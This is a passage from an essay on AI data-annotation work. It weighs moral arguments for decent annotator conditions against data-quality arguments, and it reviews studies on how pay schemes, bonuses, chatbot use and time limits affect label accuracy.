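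But this model is trained on the annotators' labels, so if they all miss veiled threats, it will tend to miss them too and confirm the wrong labels. A general-purpose language model that never saw those labels might detect the threats, but it could also miss them if the developer gives it the same incomplete guidelines.

Voting does little for much of the work that developers buy in 2026. Two lawyers asked to write an ideal answer, or a rubric for judging one, will write different texts, and a majority vote can't sensibly combine them. Klie and colleagues note that agreement scores and methods of combining labels usually don't apply when people write text. Expert review, as at Surge AI, can replace voting, but quality then depends on the reviewers. They may have deadlines and unclear instructions too, or may not know the subject, like the Outlier worker's reviewer.

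## The view that decent conditions are owed whatever the data show

Enough checking might correct the errors in exhausted annotators' labels, but the annotators would still be exhausted. Some scholars and campaigners think annotators are owed better conditions anyway, and that nobody should have to prove that better conditions would improve the labels.

Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock, in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, describe Dana, an invented Mechanical Turk worker whose rent is due the following week. Dana takes on a university survey advertised as ten minutes for $1, answers each question carefully and finishes after nearly half an hour. The payment would come to about $2 an hour, but the researcher rejects the work without explanation, pays nothing and never replies to Dana's message.

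Nothing in the story suggests that Dana's answers were bad, so someone who cared only about the data would have no complaint. Johnston and colleagues conclude that researchers should simply pay crowdworkers more. The reason they give is that many of these workers need the money for rent, food and healthcare, not that higher pay would produce better answers.

### Where the quality argument turns against workers

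If good data were the only reason to treat annotators well, a developer would have no reason to fix bad conditions that didn't harm the data, and would have a reason to make conditions worse if that improved the data.

Poor working conditions may not harm data quality, and may sometimes improve it. Snow and colleagues got labels that matched experts' from workers who may have earned less than a dollar an hour. Some experiments have found that time limits did not harm quality. An annotator may be more careful if she risks losing her pay, and Ephantus Kanyugi's outlines of wounds in crime-scene photographs may have been accurate. If data quality were the only reason to improve conditions, these would all be reasons to leave them as they are.

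Even where better conditions improve the data, the data-quality argument supports them only as far as they beat cheaper alternatives. If each annotator's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, the developer could double wages without spending more, because five annotators' combined votes would match those of the original eleven. If accuracy rose only to 77%, it would take nine annotators to match the original eleven, and the developer could afford a raise of only about 22%, even though the annotators' rent would be the same in both cases.

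Some harms to annotators do not affect the data. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) object that researchers in language technology tend to think a fair wage fulfils their ethical duties. They found 703 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 17% discussed payment and only 14 mentioned an ethics board.

One of their examples concerns privacy. Mechanical Turk gives each worker an ID that also identifies their account elsewhere on Amazon. If a researcher publishes the ID, a web search may turn up the worker's product reviews and possibly their name. Publishing the ID doesn't change any labels, so a measure of data quality wouldn't detect the loss of privacy.

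Shmueli and colleagues recommend judging such work by the three principles of the Belmont Report, which a US national commission produced in 1978. It followed the scandal of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated so that they could observe the disease. The principles are:

- **Respect for persons:** recognise people's autonomy, and protect those who have less of it.
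- **Beneficence:** consider whether the benefits of the research outweigh the risks.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits fairly.

Data quality still matters under this view, because a distressing task is harder to justify if its labels turn out to be useless. But good labels don't excuse every harm to annotators.

The US rules based on these principles mostly bind academics and leave out industry research, so for an AI company this is a moral argument with little legal force. Even in universities, the rules apply only if crowdworkers count as "human subjects". Shmueli and colleagues call this a grey area, because it depends on whether the researcher obtains information about the worker, and they recommend following the principles either way. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, wrongly credits them with the view that crowdworkers do count.

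### Quality as conformity to the client

Another objection is that "quality" is not a neutral standard. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. People at annotation companies who were asked to define quality gave versions of the same answer, that "quality means doing what the client expects."

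A client of the Sofia company wanted faces labelled by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The annotator who managed the project thought it was easy and recalled that nobody had asked him questions about it. But the client's scheme had no label for someone who belonged to none of the seven groups, however well the annotators agreed about who looked "Latino" or over 65.

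In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, and let them choose the categories. The annotators wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Miceli and colleagues observe that they tried to decide by guessing what the client would value, when they could have asked what the data contained. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client told her it was wrong, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

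Workers on platforms have even less room to disagree. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a study of data work in Venezuela and Argentina, describes a task in which workers had to decide whether images were racist. The instructions did not count a plainly antisemitic meme as racist. A worker who labelled it racist would have been wrong by the client's standard, and the platforms ban people whose scores are too low. One Venezuelan worker with diabetes paid for her own insulin and had no other source of income, so disputing a label would have been a serious risk for her.

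This complicates any test of whether bad conditions harm data. If accuracy means agreement with the client, frightened workers may score higher than secure ones because they are more obedient. In an experiment, insecurity could then appear to improve quality, even if the secure workers had noticed real faults in the instructions.

The objection has limits. Developers often have good reason to want conformity, especially when annotators are standing in for the people who designed the model. Some labels also have a factual basis that doesn't depend on the client, such as the outlines of car damage that the Sofia company drew on photographs. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardisation isn't harmful in itself, and some of the annotators they met found the work easier with clear instructions. The objection is much stronger when a client sorts people into disputed groups or leaves out something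 that annotators can see. It doesn't prove that annotators are owed decent conditions, only that a high quality score isn't enough to show their conditions are acceptable.

### The pursuit of quality in full-time jobs

The salaried industry described in *Whose AI Dream?* also offers equipment, pensions and insurance. All 25 Indian annotators Wang and colleagues interviewed had studied engineering or technology, and more than half had seen annotation as a first step towards an engineering job in AI. At the time of the interviews, 14 had full-time jobs and six were looking for work.

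All twelve data buyers interviewed named quality and cost as their two main concerns. Annotation firms responded with several rounds of checks. There was usually one quality analyst for every four or five annotators, and the analyst inspected every attribute in every file. A senior analyst or team leader then rechecked a sample, and a project manager made a final inspection. By then accuracy was usually around 98%, and some annotators said their firms wanted no errors at all.

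Rejected work went back to the annotator the next morning, but redoing it didn't count towards that day's target. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Slow techniques, such as labelling every part of an image, had the same targets as quick ones. People typically worked eight to ten hours a day and sometimes twelve, with no pay for the extra time. Those who consistently met their targets received praise but no bonus.

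This system met the buyers' own standard. The 98% is the accuracy of files that several people had already corrected, so it doesn't show that pressure made anyone more accurate. Wang and colleagues also think that firms sometimes harmed their own work by skipping training to save time. But a buyer who receives files that are 98% accurate has no obvious quality-related reason to ask about unpaid overtime. If the buyer asks for 99%, the firm may reach it by adding another layer of inspection, which puts more pressure on the annotators.

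One annotator described a client who rejected images because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel. The original guidelines hadn't asked for this, and the two could be hard to tell apart. He also pointed out that the distinction sometimes didn't matter, because the images were for self-driving cars that would keep 30 centimetres away from any object they detected, whatever lay behind a fence. His superiors mistook this sensible point about the data's purpose for laziness.

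These interviews took place during the pandemic, when about a third of the annotators had lost a job, so conditions may be better in easier times. Still, the interviews show that a salaried job and a client who cares about quality don't guarantee decent treatment.

### What is owed, and by whom

The moral view needs a standard for what counts as decent. The Buenos Aires company paid its annotators $1.70 an hour, then the legal minimum in Argentina, which left them well below the poverty line. Yet the annotators Miceli and Posada interviewed were satisfied, because their previous jobs had been worse. A buyer could fairly say the work had improved their lives.

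Johnston and colleagues accept part of this. They want researchers to keep using Mechanical Turk but pay more, because abandoning it would hurt the people who depend on it. If an underpaid job is someone's best option, that is a good reason not to take it away, but it doesn't show that the pay is fair. The harder problem is that buyers may respond to higher prices by buying less work.

Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse, recruits people such as social workers and journalists who have experienced abuse or supported its victims. On one project it paid them about ten times the usual Indian rate, limited sessions to 90 minutes a week and offered counselling. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) regard a minimum wage as only the first step. They argue that people whose knowledge shapes a dataset deserve a reward that reflects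 its value, and they want the people most harmed by online abuse to be able to hold AI companies to account.

The funder accepted Tattle's project only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets made this way. The contributors also wanted different things. Most were satisfied with the pay, but one person from an earlier project had declined to return because they expected more. Most also thought that Tattle should decide how to deal with the social media platforms that might use the data. Agreeing that Dana deserved to be paid is easier than agreeing on how much say annotators should have over a finished dataset.

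It is also unclear who has the duty to improve conditions. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinational corporations to protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which surveyed data workers, says sociologists and computer scientists are also obliged to help. Miceli and colleagues found so many layers between client and annotator that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. Clients and vendors can blame each other for low wages, with vendors citing the client's budget.

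### Whether the two arguments can be held together

Tattle's difficulties help explain why many people who care about annotators still talk about data quality. Some buyers will pay for better data but not for fairness. An intern at the Sofia company suspected that clients would prefer a supplier "that doesn't ask too many questions" about ethics.

Academics may be easier to persuade. When Johnston and colleagues surveyed academic users of crowdsourcing in 2018 and 2021, most respondents said they would publicly commit to a minimum hourly wage, and the researchers built a website where academics could do so. But saying yes in a survey is easy, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' wages had not meaningfully increased despite growing awareness of the problem.

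Miceli and Posada use both arguments. They condemn a system that keeps workers poor and obedient, then ask why clients would want to change it. They answer that the engineers they interviewed found outsourcing companies more expensive than platforms but better, partly because the same team stayed on a project throughout. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), a study of how to collect difficult language data, also mentions ethical reasons for paying fair wages and offers its own good results as "weak evidence" for doing so. The evidence is weak because good data from fairly paid workers doesn't show what badly paid workers would have produced.

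The moral argument for decent conditions is compatible with the argument from data quality. A factory owner should provide fire exits whether or not they improve the shirts, and can still welcome better sewing from workers who feel safe. The arguments conflict only when decent conditions cost more than the resulting improvement in the data is worth, and someone who thinks the conditions are owed will then insist on them anyway. That person can still use evidence about quality to choose between longer deadlines and more training, or to persuade a buyer to go beyond the minimum.

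Advocates who use only the quality argument, because it is more persuasive, take a risk. A buyer who raised pay to get better labels may cut it again when a cheaper way to check them appears. Advocates whose case depends on bad conditions producing bad data will also be tempted to overrate weak studies that support it and explain away studies that contradict it. If they think annotators deserve decent pay in any case, they can accept the result of an experiment in which higher pay makes no difference to the labels.

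## Does the way annotators are paid change what they produce?

Annotators' pay can differ in amount, in whether it is per item or per hour, and in whether it depends on accuracy. A buyer can change each of these separately, for example by doubling a piece rate, replacing it with an hourly wage, or adding an accuracy bonus, and a result for one change may not hold for the others.

Hourly pay is hard to control under a flat fee. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Compensation of Crowdsourcing Work*, checked completion times in three online surveys whose flat fees were meant to match the UK minimum wage. About 76% of the workers worked fast enough to earn more than the intended hourly rate, and 24% earned less. Some of the slower workers were probably distracted and others careful, but a flat fee gives both groups a low hourly rate.

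### Rewarding what the buyer can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard theory of this problem in 1991. Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier for an employer to measure than others. Workers have limited time and attention, so if the employer rewards only what is easy to measure, they will shift effort away from everything else. Stronger rewards shift more effort. When something important is hard to measure, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

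In annotation, any buyer can count labels, but checking them costs money. Suppose a buyer pays 5p a label, and an annotator can work carefully or quickly:

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Labels per hour | 60 | 180 |
| Earnings per hour | £3 | £9 |
| Wrong labels per hour | 3 | 36 |
| Wrong labels caught per hour, if the buyer checks one in ten | 0.3 | 3.6 |

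Working quickly pays three times as much. If the buyer fines her an amount F for each error caught, care pays better only when

3 − 0.3F > 9 − 3.6F,

which means that F must exceed about £1.82, the pay for 36 labels. At that point she would earn about £2.45 an hour either way.

Most buyers only refuse to pay for bad labels, which is a much weaker deterrent than this kind of fine. Even if the buyer checked every label and paid only for the correct ones, the careful annotator would earn £2.85 an hour and the quick one £7.20. Doubling the piece rate wouldn't help either, because careful work would then pay £6 an hour and quick work £18, and the fine needed to deter quick work would double too.

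The threat of losing future work can deter careless annotation as a large fine would, and under efficiency wage theory, well-paid workers have more to lose. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but an annotator could label 30 comments and spend the rest of the hour on her phone.

The example assumes she cares only about money. Many people also want to do a job properly, so the theory predicts the direction of pay's effect but not its size.

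### Paying more for the same work

In an experiment published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people to put shuffled photographs from traffic cameras back in order. The cameras had taken them two seconds apart, which made the task hard when traffic was slow. The Penn Gazette, reporting a talk by Watts, describes three levels of pay and a clear result: people who earned more sorted more photographs, but no more accurately. (The magazine also mentions a bonus for accuracy, but later researchers describe the payments as fixed for each task.)

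Mason and Watts asked the workers afterwards what they thought the task was worth. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that workers named more than they had received, and that better-paid workers named higher figures. The workers seem to have based their idea of fair pay on what the buyer offered, which psychologists call anchoring. Workers who feel slightly underpaid whatever the rate have no special reason to take extra care when it is high.

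Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues made a similar observation in 2011, and Yin and colleagues don't find it surprising. A worker paid a fixed amount per task gains more by doing the minimum and starting the next task than by improving the current one.

Yet Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that simply paying more improved quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find spelling mistakes in an article, without telling them that exactly 20 had been planted. Everyone accepted the job for $0.50. Those who then learned that they would get another dollar whatever they found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered nothing extra.

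The researchers also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic payment. Among those with no bonus, the guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Ho and colleagues concluded that workers ordinarily fear rejection and work harder to avoid it, even when nobody has told them what counts as good enough. They express this as

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

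where U is what a worker expects to gain from doing work of quality q, p is the basic payment, b is any bonus, and c is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether she will get the money.

Suppose a worker thinks careful work would raise her chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. The extra care is then worth 7.5 cents to her if the task pays $0.50, and 22.5 cents if it pays $1.50. But if she is sure the buyer will accept anything, extra care is worth nothing at either price. This could explain why higher pay improved the proofreading but not the photograph sorting, where Mason and Watts's instructions may have given people a clearer idea of what they had to do.

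The explanation doesn't fit all of the results. Working back from the reported differences, the extra dollar bought about 1.5 more mistakes even among workers with the guarantee, who should have had nothing to fear. Perhaps they didn't believe the guarantee, or they thought that a generous buyer deserved better work. Surprise doesn't seem to be the reason. In another experiment, on spotting differences between images, paying $1.50 instead of $0.50 improved the answers by a similar amount whether workers learned of the extra dollar before or after accepting. (In a study of three-hour jobs on the freelance site oDesk, which Ho and colleagues cite, an unexpected raise from $3 to $4 an hour did produce better work than offering $4 from the start.)

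These results count against the view that decent conditions and good data always go together. The guarantee made the proofreaders less thorough, and the extra dollar made them more thorough. Workers who had both found about as many mistakes as those who had neither.

### Paying by the item or by the minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared payment methods while keeping hourly earnings similar. The task came from a volunteer astronomy project. When a planet passes in front of a star, the star dims slightly, so a graph of its brightness shows a dip. Workers drew a box around each dip that might be a planet. Some of the graphs contained simulated planets, so the researchers had the correct answers for those.

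They randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to earn about 2 cents for each box, 3.3 cents for each graph, or 8 cents a minute:

| Payment | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Planet dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

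People paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most planets, particularly in the hardest graphs. People paid per box drew far more boxes, and more of them were wrong. Mao and colleagues point out that this needn't be dishonest, since someone who gains from every planet may start to "see" them in ambiguous data.

The form of payment therefore affected both the number and the kind of mistakes people made. Annotators who are paid the same amount for every forum comment will tend to overlook veiled threats, while those paid for each threat they report will tend to report harmless jokes as threats. Either error would be systematic if the whole team were paid the same way.

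At these speeds, a graph cost about 4.6 cents under hourly pay and 3.3 cents at the piece rate, so the buyer could have collected seven piece-rate opinions for the price of five hourly ones. The extra opinions might have been the better purchase for clear dips, but they would have added little for faint dips that most hurried people miss. Workers on hourly pay were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the others, even though the system ended the session of anyone who did nothing for three minutes.

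Workers had motives besides immediate payment. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, a significant number said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that a rejection would lower their approval rate, and others didn't want to submit bad data. This may be why few behaved as badly as a purely selfish person would have under these payment schemes.

Mason and Watts also tested a quota as an alternative to the piece rate. Workers received money only after finishing a whole bundle of items. The quota produced better work at lower cost, but it moved risk onto workers, who got nothing for a bundle they couldn't finish. The former Outlier worker whose unpaid tasks expired after an hour described the same risk.

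Outside annotation, piece rates have sometimes worked very well. Mao and colleagues summarise Edward Lazear's 2000 study of Safelite Glass, which fits car windscreens. When Safelite replaced hourly wages with piece rates, it became 44% more productive and its workers earned more. But Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless fitting, and customers can come back to complain about a badly fitted windscreen. A mislabelled comment may go unnoticed among thousands of others in a training set. Lazear's result supports piece rates where bad work soon becomes obvious, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict.

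### Paying for accuracy

Buyers who can recognise good work can pay extra for it, but early tests of this were discouraging. In 2011 Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk, and most made little difference. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses for good work were only three cents, on top of a basic payment of 30 cents.

Two of the 14 schemes improved quality, and both linked a worker's pay to other workers' answers. Such schemes are useful to a buyer who has no answer key, but they can penalise the best annotator on a team. If she is the only one who recognises veiled threats, she will lose money by labelling them correctly and will soon learn to give the answer most others give.

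Yin and colleagues tested much larger bonuses relative to the base pay. Workers received one cent for a task plus 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents if they did well. In one experiment they had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and in the other they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind. When the bonus was the same for both, its size had no detectable effect on the quality of the work or the time workers spent on it.

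Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 picture differences more than those who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse by 0.62, even though they now had the same bonus as those who had been at 4 cents throughout. A vendor that cuts its rates mid-project may therefore get worse work than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

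Yin and colleagues' experiments had no group without a bonus, so they couldn't show whether bonuses helped at all. Ho and colleagues included such a group. They offered other proofreaders a bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. A five-cent bonus had little effect, but larger bonuses helped, and each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. In their main experiment, a $1 accuracy bonus improved the work as much as giving everyone an extra dollar, but it cost less in total ($0.97 per worker compared with $1.50) because many people missed the target.

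The target mattered too. Workers improved when they had to find 25% or 75% as many mistakes as others found, but a target of 100% produced no clear benefit, perhaps because some people gave up. The article contained 20 mistakes, so a target of five was about as demanding as the 25% target. Yet people with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than people with the target of five, probably because they didn't know how many would be enough.

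Bonuses improved accuracy much less on two other tasks. People copying out handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. People transcribing short recordings of heavily accented speech were only 75.4% accurate, but the bonus didn't help them either, presumably because they couldn't understand some of the words however motivated they were.

To predict whether a bonus will improve the work, Ho and colleagues suggest that a buyer first run a small trial at a fixed price and see whether people who spend longer do better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, while time made no significant difference to the accuracy of either kind of transcription. The test isn't conclusive, because people who choose to spend longer may differ in other ways, but it costs very little.

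The largest recent test of a bonus also found no effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They paid each person £1.95 and promised half of them another £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The annotators offered the bonus were no more accurate than the rest.

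For a typical annotator, a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5p, less than 4% of the basic payment. Some of the questions were also difficult in a way that effort alone might not overcome. Annotators caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, so by Ho and colleagues' test a bonus was unlikely to help. (After the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and attitudes, slower annotators did turn out to be somewhat more accurate.)

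### When items need different amounts of work

A flat price per item creates a problem when some items take much longer than others. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied this at Amazon in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Workers had to draw a box around every face in photographs that contained between one and 14 faces. They earned $0.16 for a photograph with up to seven faces and $0.44 for one with more, so within each group they were paid nothing extra for additional faces. Quality fell as the number of faces rose.

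The researchers tried two ways of paying for each face as a remedy, and both scored lower than flat prices. Scores were out of 100 and measured how closely the workers' boxes matched the correct ones, with zero for a missed face. Flat prices scored 73.7. Setting each photograph's price in advance at four cents a face scored 69.1. Advertising four cents for the whole photograph and paying the rest afterwards, according to how many faces the worker had boxed correctly, scored 59.5.

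Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers didn't want to commit to a job with a low advertised price and no guarantee of further pay. When workers could see the prices in advance, they chose the crowded, better-paid photographs first. But workers in each group could annotate as many photographs as they liked, and the flat-price results came from only 24 people, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have affected the comparison.

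Showing workers their results on occasional gold questions raised the score to 75.5, and adding warnings and bonuses linked to those results raised it further. A bonus may work better when workers find out during the job whether they are earning it.

### Why the experiments disagree

One possible reason is that buyers can check some kinds of work more easily than others. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cites several studies in which higher pay improved work that a buyer could verify. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same article counts sorting photographs as easy to check, and higher pay didn't improve that. Whether workers think their work will be checked probably matters more than whether the buyer could check it.

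For higher pay to improve quality, extra effort must also be able to improve the answer. An annotator who is paid more may read an article twice, but rereading won't make up for not knowing the rules for reporting emissions. Even when effort helps, some people won't respond to higher pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study in which highly engaged and thoroughly disengaged workers both seemed indifferent to money, while those in between did better work when paid more. The average effect of a raise therefore depends on how many of each kind of worker a project has.

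Some pay experiments measure only changes in effort, while others also measure changes in who does the work. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders had all accepted the same $0.50 before learning about any bonus, so the bonus couldn't have attracted better workers. A real buyer advertises the pay first, which may attract careless people or better ones, as Kazai and colleagues' book-page experiment suggested. An advertised pay rise could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than one offered to people who have already accepted a job.

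The size of a bonus also matters. Annotators may not notice a bonus of a few cents, and doubling an already generous one gains little. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, a bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Nearly all of these experiments used short tasks with known answers, so they are a weak guide to the expert work that developers now buy. A vendor can easily count the rubrics an expert writes, or the criteria in each rubric, but needs another expert to judge whether those criteria reward good answers. If the vendor pays per rubric, the expert earns more by quickly filling each one with obvious criteria. Holmström and Milgrom's theory supports hourly pay and careful review for this kind of work, but an experiment on finding spelling mistakes can't show how much difference they would make.

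### Letting a chatbot do the work

An annotator can now use a chatbot to hurry without making many more mistakes. Suppose she pastes each comment into a chatbot and copies its answer, which takes ten seconds and is right 90% of the time. At 5p a label, she earns £18 an hour. She submits 36 wrong labels an hour, as many as the quick annotator, but her accuracy score is better because she labels twice as many comments.

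A fine of £1.82 was enough to discourage haste, but under that fine the annotator would still earn about £11.45 an hour by using the chatbot, compared with £2.45 for careful work. Careful work would pay better only if the fine exceeded £4.55, the pay for 91 labels. If the chatbot were more accurate than the annotator, no fine for errors could make her own work more profitable.

Hourly pay removes the extra money an annotator could earn by using a chatbot to finish more tasks, but she may still be tempted to use one and rest in the time it saves. Well-paid workers have a reason to do this too, since a lawyer paid $300 an hour could save effort by asking a chatbot to draft a rubric.

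The 2023 estimate that at least a third of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model comes from a single summarising task. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimate isn't a reliable guide to how common the practice is in 2026, especially among experts working for vendors. For some purposes, the practice does harm even when the answers are good. For example, a developer who pays for people's preferences may unknowingly train a reward model on a chatbot's preferences instead.

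In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators reviewed emissions figures that they were told an AI had supplied, although the researchers had chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. Half of the annotators could reject a figure with one click. The others also had to enter the correct value, for no extra pay, and they rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

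People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of the errors than sceptics did. If a buyer pays annotators the same for accepting an AI's suggestion as for correcting it, they earn more for their time by accepting it.

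## Does time pressure lower label accuracy?

In several experiments, time limits did not measurably worsen labels, and in one they improved them. Annotators paid per item choose their own pace but earn less if they work slowly. A buyer can also set the pace by hiding each item after a few seconds, closing a task when a timer runs out, or requiring a certain number of items a day.

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked CrowdFlower workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search query, some with a time limit and some without, and compared their answers with editors' judgments. Time limits improved overall quality, which was best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl gave people 15,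 30 or 60 seconds for a similar task and found no significant difference in quality. People were also at least as accurate when they judged a well-chosen paragraph instead of the full document, and usually more accurate. Much of the reading that a time limit prevents may therefore not improve accuracy.

A deadline may also help annotators concentrate. Many of the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed did something else while waiting for a required minimum time to pass. Psychologists have found similar benefits outside annotation, but only up to a point. In one study, mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension, but severe pressure reduced it.

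### The speed-accuracy curve

Accuracy usually climbs steeply in the first moments of attention and then flattens. A simple formula for such a curve is

accuracy after time t = c − (c − g)e^(−t/τ),

where g is the accuracy of a pure guess, c is the best the annotator could do with unlimited time, and τ (tau) measures how slowly the task yields to effort. After a time τ, she has made about 63% of the improvement she will ever make. After 3τ, she has made 95% of it.

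Suppose an annotator would be right half the time by guessing and 95% of the time with unlimited time. τ might be two seconds for deciding whether the comment about the brother and the lunch is a threat, and two minutes for checking a medical claim against a reference work.

| Time allowed | Judging the comment | Checking the medical claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 78% | 51% |
| 8 seconds | 94% | 53% |
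| 3 minutes | 95% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 91% |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 95% |

An eight-second limit would barely affect accuracy in spotting insults but would reduce checking doses almost to guesswork. To judge whether a limit lowers accuracy, researchers need to find the point at which extra time stops helping on that particular task. The three-minute deadlines that Google's raters reported would be generous for spotting insults but not for checking doses.

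The smooth curve is also an average over many items. An annotator checking a single medical claim may learn nothing until she opens the right page, and then know the answer at once. If the timer runs out just before that, she is still guessing after spending nearly all the time she needed.

### Naming a dog in a tenth of a second

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, measured accuracy at three viewing times in a visual task. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, trained them to recognise ten breeds of dog, and admitted them to the main test only if they could identify at least 27 out of 30 dogs with no time limit. Each person then classified 250 more photographs, which appeared for 100 milliseconds for a third of the group and for 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds for the others. A burst of other images followed each photograph to stop people from processing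 it further, and they then had unlimited time to choose a breed.

| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the frame | Photographs on which three voters reached a consensus | Accuracy of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 88% | 69% | 161 of 250 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 ms | 98% | 95% | 212 of 250 | 99.95% |
| 2,500 ms | 96% | 88% | 203 of 250 | 100% |

(The average accuracies count Yorkshire and Cairn terriers as one breed, because people often confused them.)

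Looking ten times as long raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and looking even longer didn't raise it further. The slight fall at 2,500 milliseconds may be due to boredom, since four of the ten people in that group complained of having to wait. It may also be chance, because one or two careless people could produce a two-point gap in a group of ten. No group could look at the dogs for as long as they wanted, so the experiment can't show whether a one-second limit lowers accuracy.

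The consensus figures look like a triumph for checking over working conditions. People who saw each dog for a tenth of a second produced labels that were more than 99% accurate, provided that the researchers kept only photographs with a two-thirds majority. But at that speed, 89 of the 250 photographs had no such majority. (If any two matching votes had been enough, people who were 88% accurate should have agreed on far more than 161, so the rule probably required more than two thirds, which with three voters means all of them.)

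A developer who discards those 89 photographs gets a clean dataset with too few difficult pictures, such as dogs in the distance. A model trained on it may do badly on distant dogs, even though every label it learned from was right. Lim and colleagues suggest showing the leftover photographs again instead, for longer or to more people. The fast round then identifies the items that need more time.

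Lim and colleagues proposed view limits partly for the workers' sake, because a flat fee gives everyone about the same hourly wage if they all spend about the same time on a task. They also concluded from a mood questionnaire that workers prefer shorter limits. But in written comments, six of the ten people who had 100 milliseconds said that it was too short.

### Planning for mistakes

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues sped up labeling until mistakes were certain. A later book chapter by Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), describes a technique that "makes errors normal and even inevitable" and then uses software to work out the true labels.

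Suppose a worker watches pictures flash past at ten a second and presses a key whenever she sees a dog. By the time she presses it, three or four more pictures have gone by, so the software can't tell which one she meant. It therefore shows the same pictures to other workers in different random orders. A picture of a truck might come just before one worker's keypress by chance, but only the picture of the dog will come shortly before nearly every worker's keypress. The software can then pick out the dog using an estimate of how long people take to react.

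This works because shuffling the pictures turns a delay shared by every worker into random error, which combining their answers can remove. Shuffling doesn't correct mistakes caused by the picture itself. If a dog is too small for anyone to notice in a tenth of a second, every worker will miss it regardless of the order.

### Limits on looking, on finishing and on the day's work

The dog experiment limited only how long people could look. An annotator under that limit can still take time to think about what she saw and submit an answer, and she doesn't lose her pay for answering slowly.

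A time limit on the whole task also covers reading the instructions, looking things up and typing, and an annotator who runs out of time may have nothing to submit. Justin Cheng, Jaime Teevan and Michael Bernstein used such limits in a 2015 study, disabling submissions when the time was up and counting unfinished work as wrong. This suited their purpose of estimating how long a task takes so that a buyer can price it. In ordinary work, an annotator who isn't paid for unfinished tasks has good reason to enter a guess in the last few seconds, which looks to the buyer like any other label. Lim and colleagues warn against letting tasks expire without payment. They also point out that a limit of several minutes, unlike one of a second or two, stops people from taking a break when they need one.

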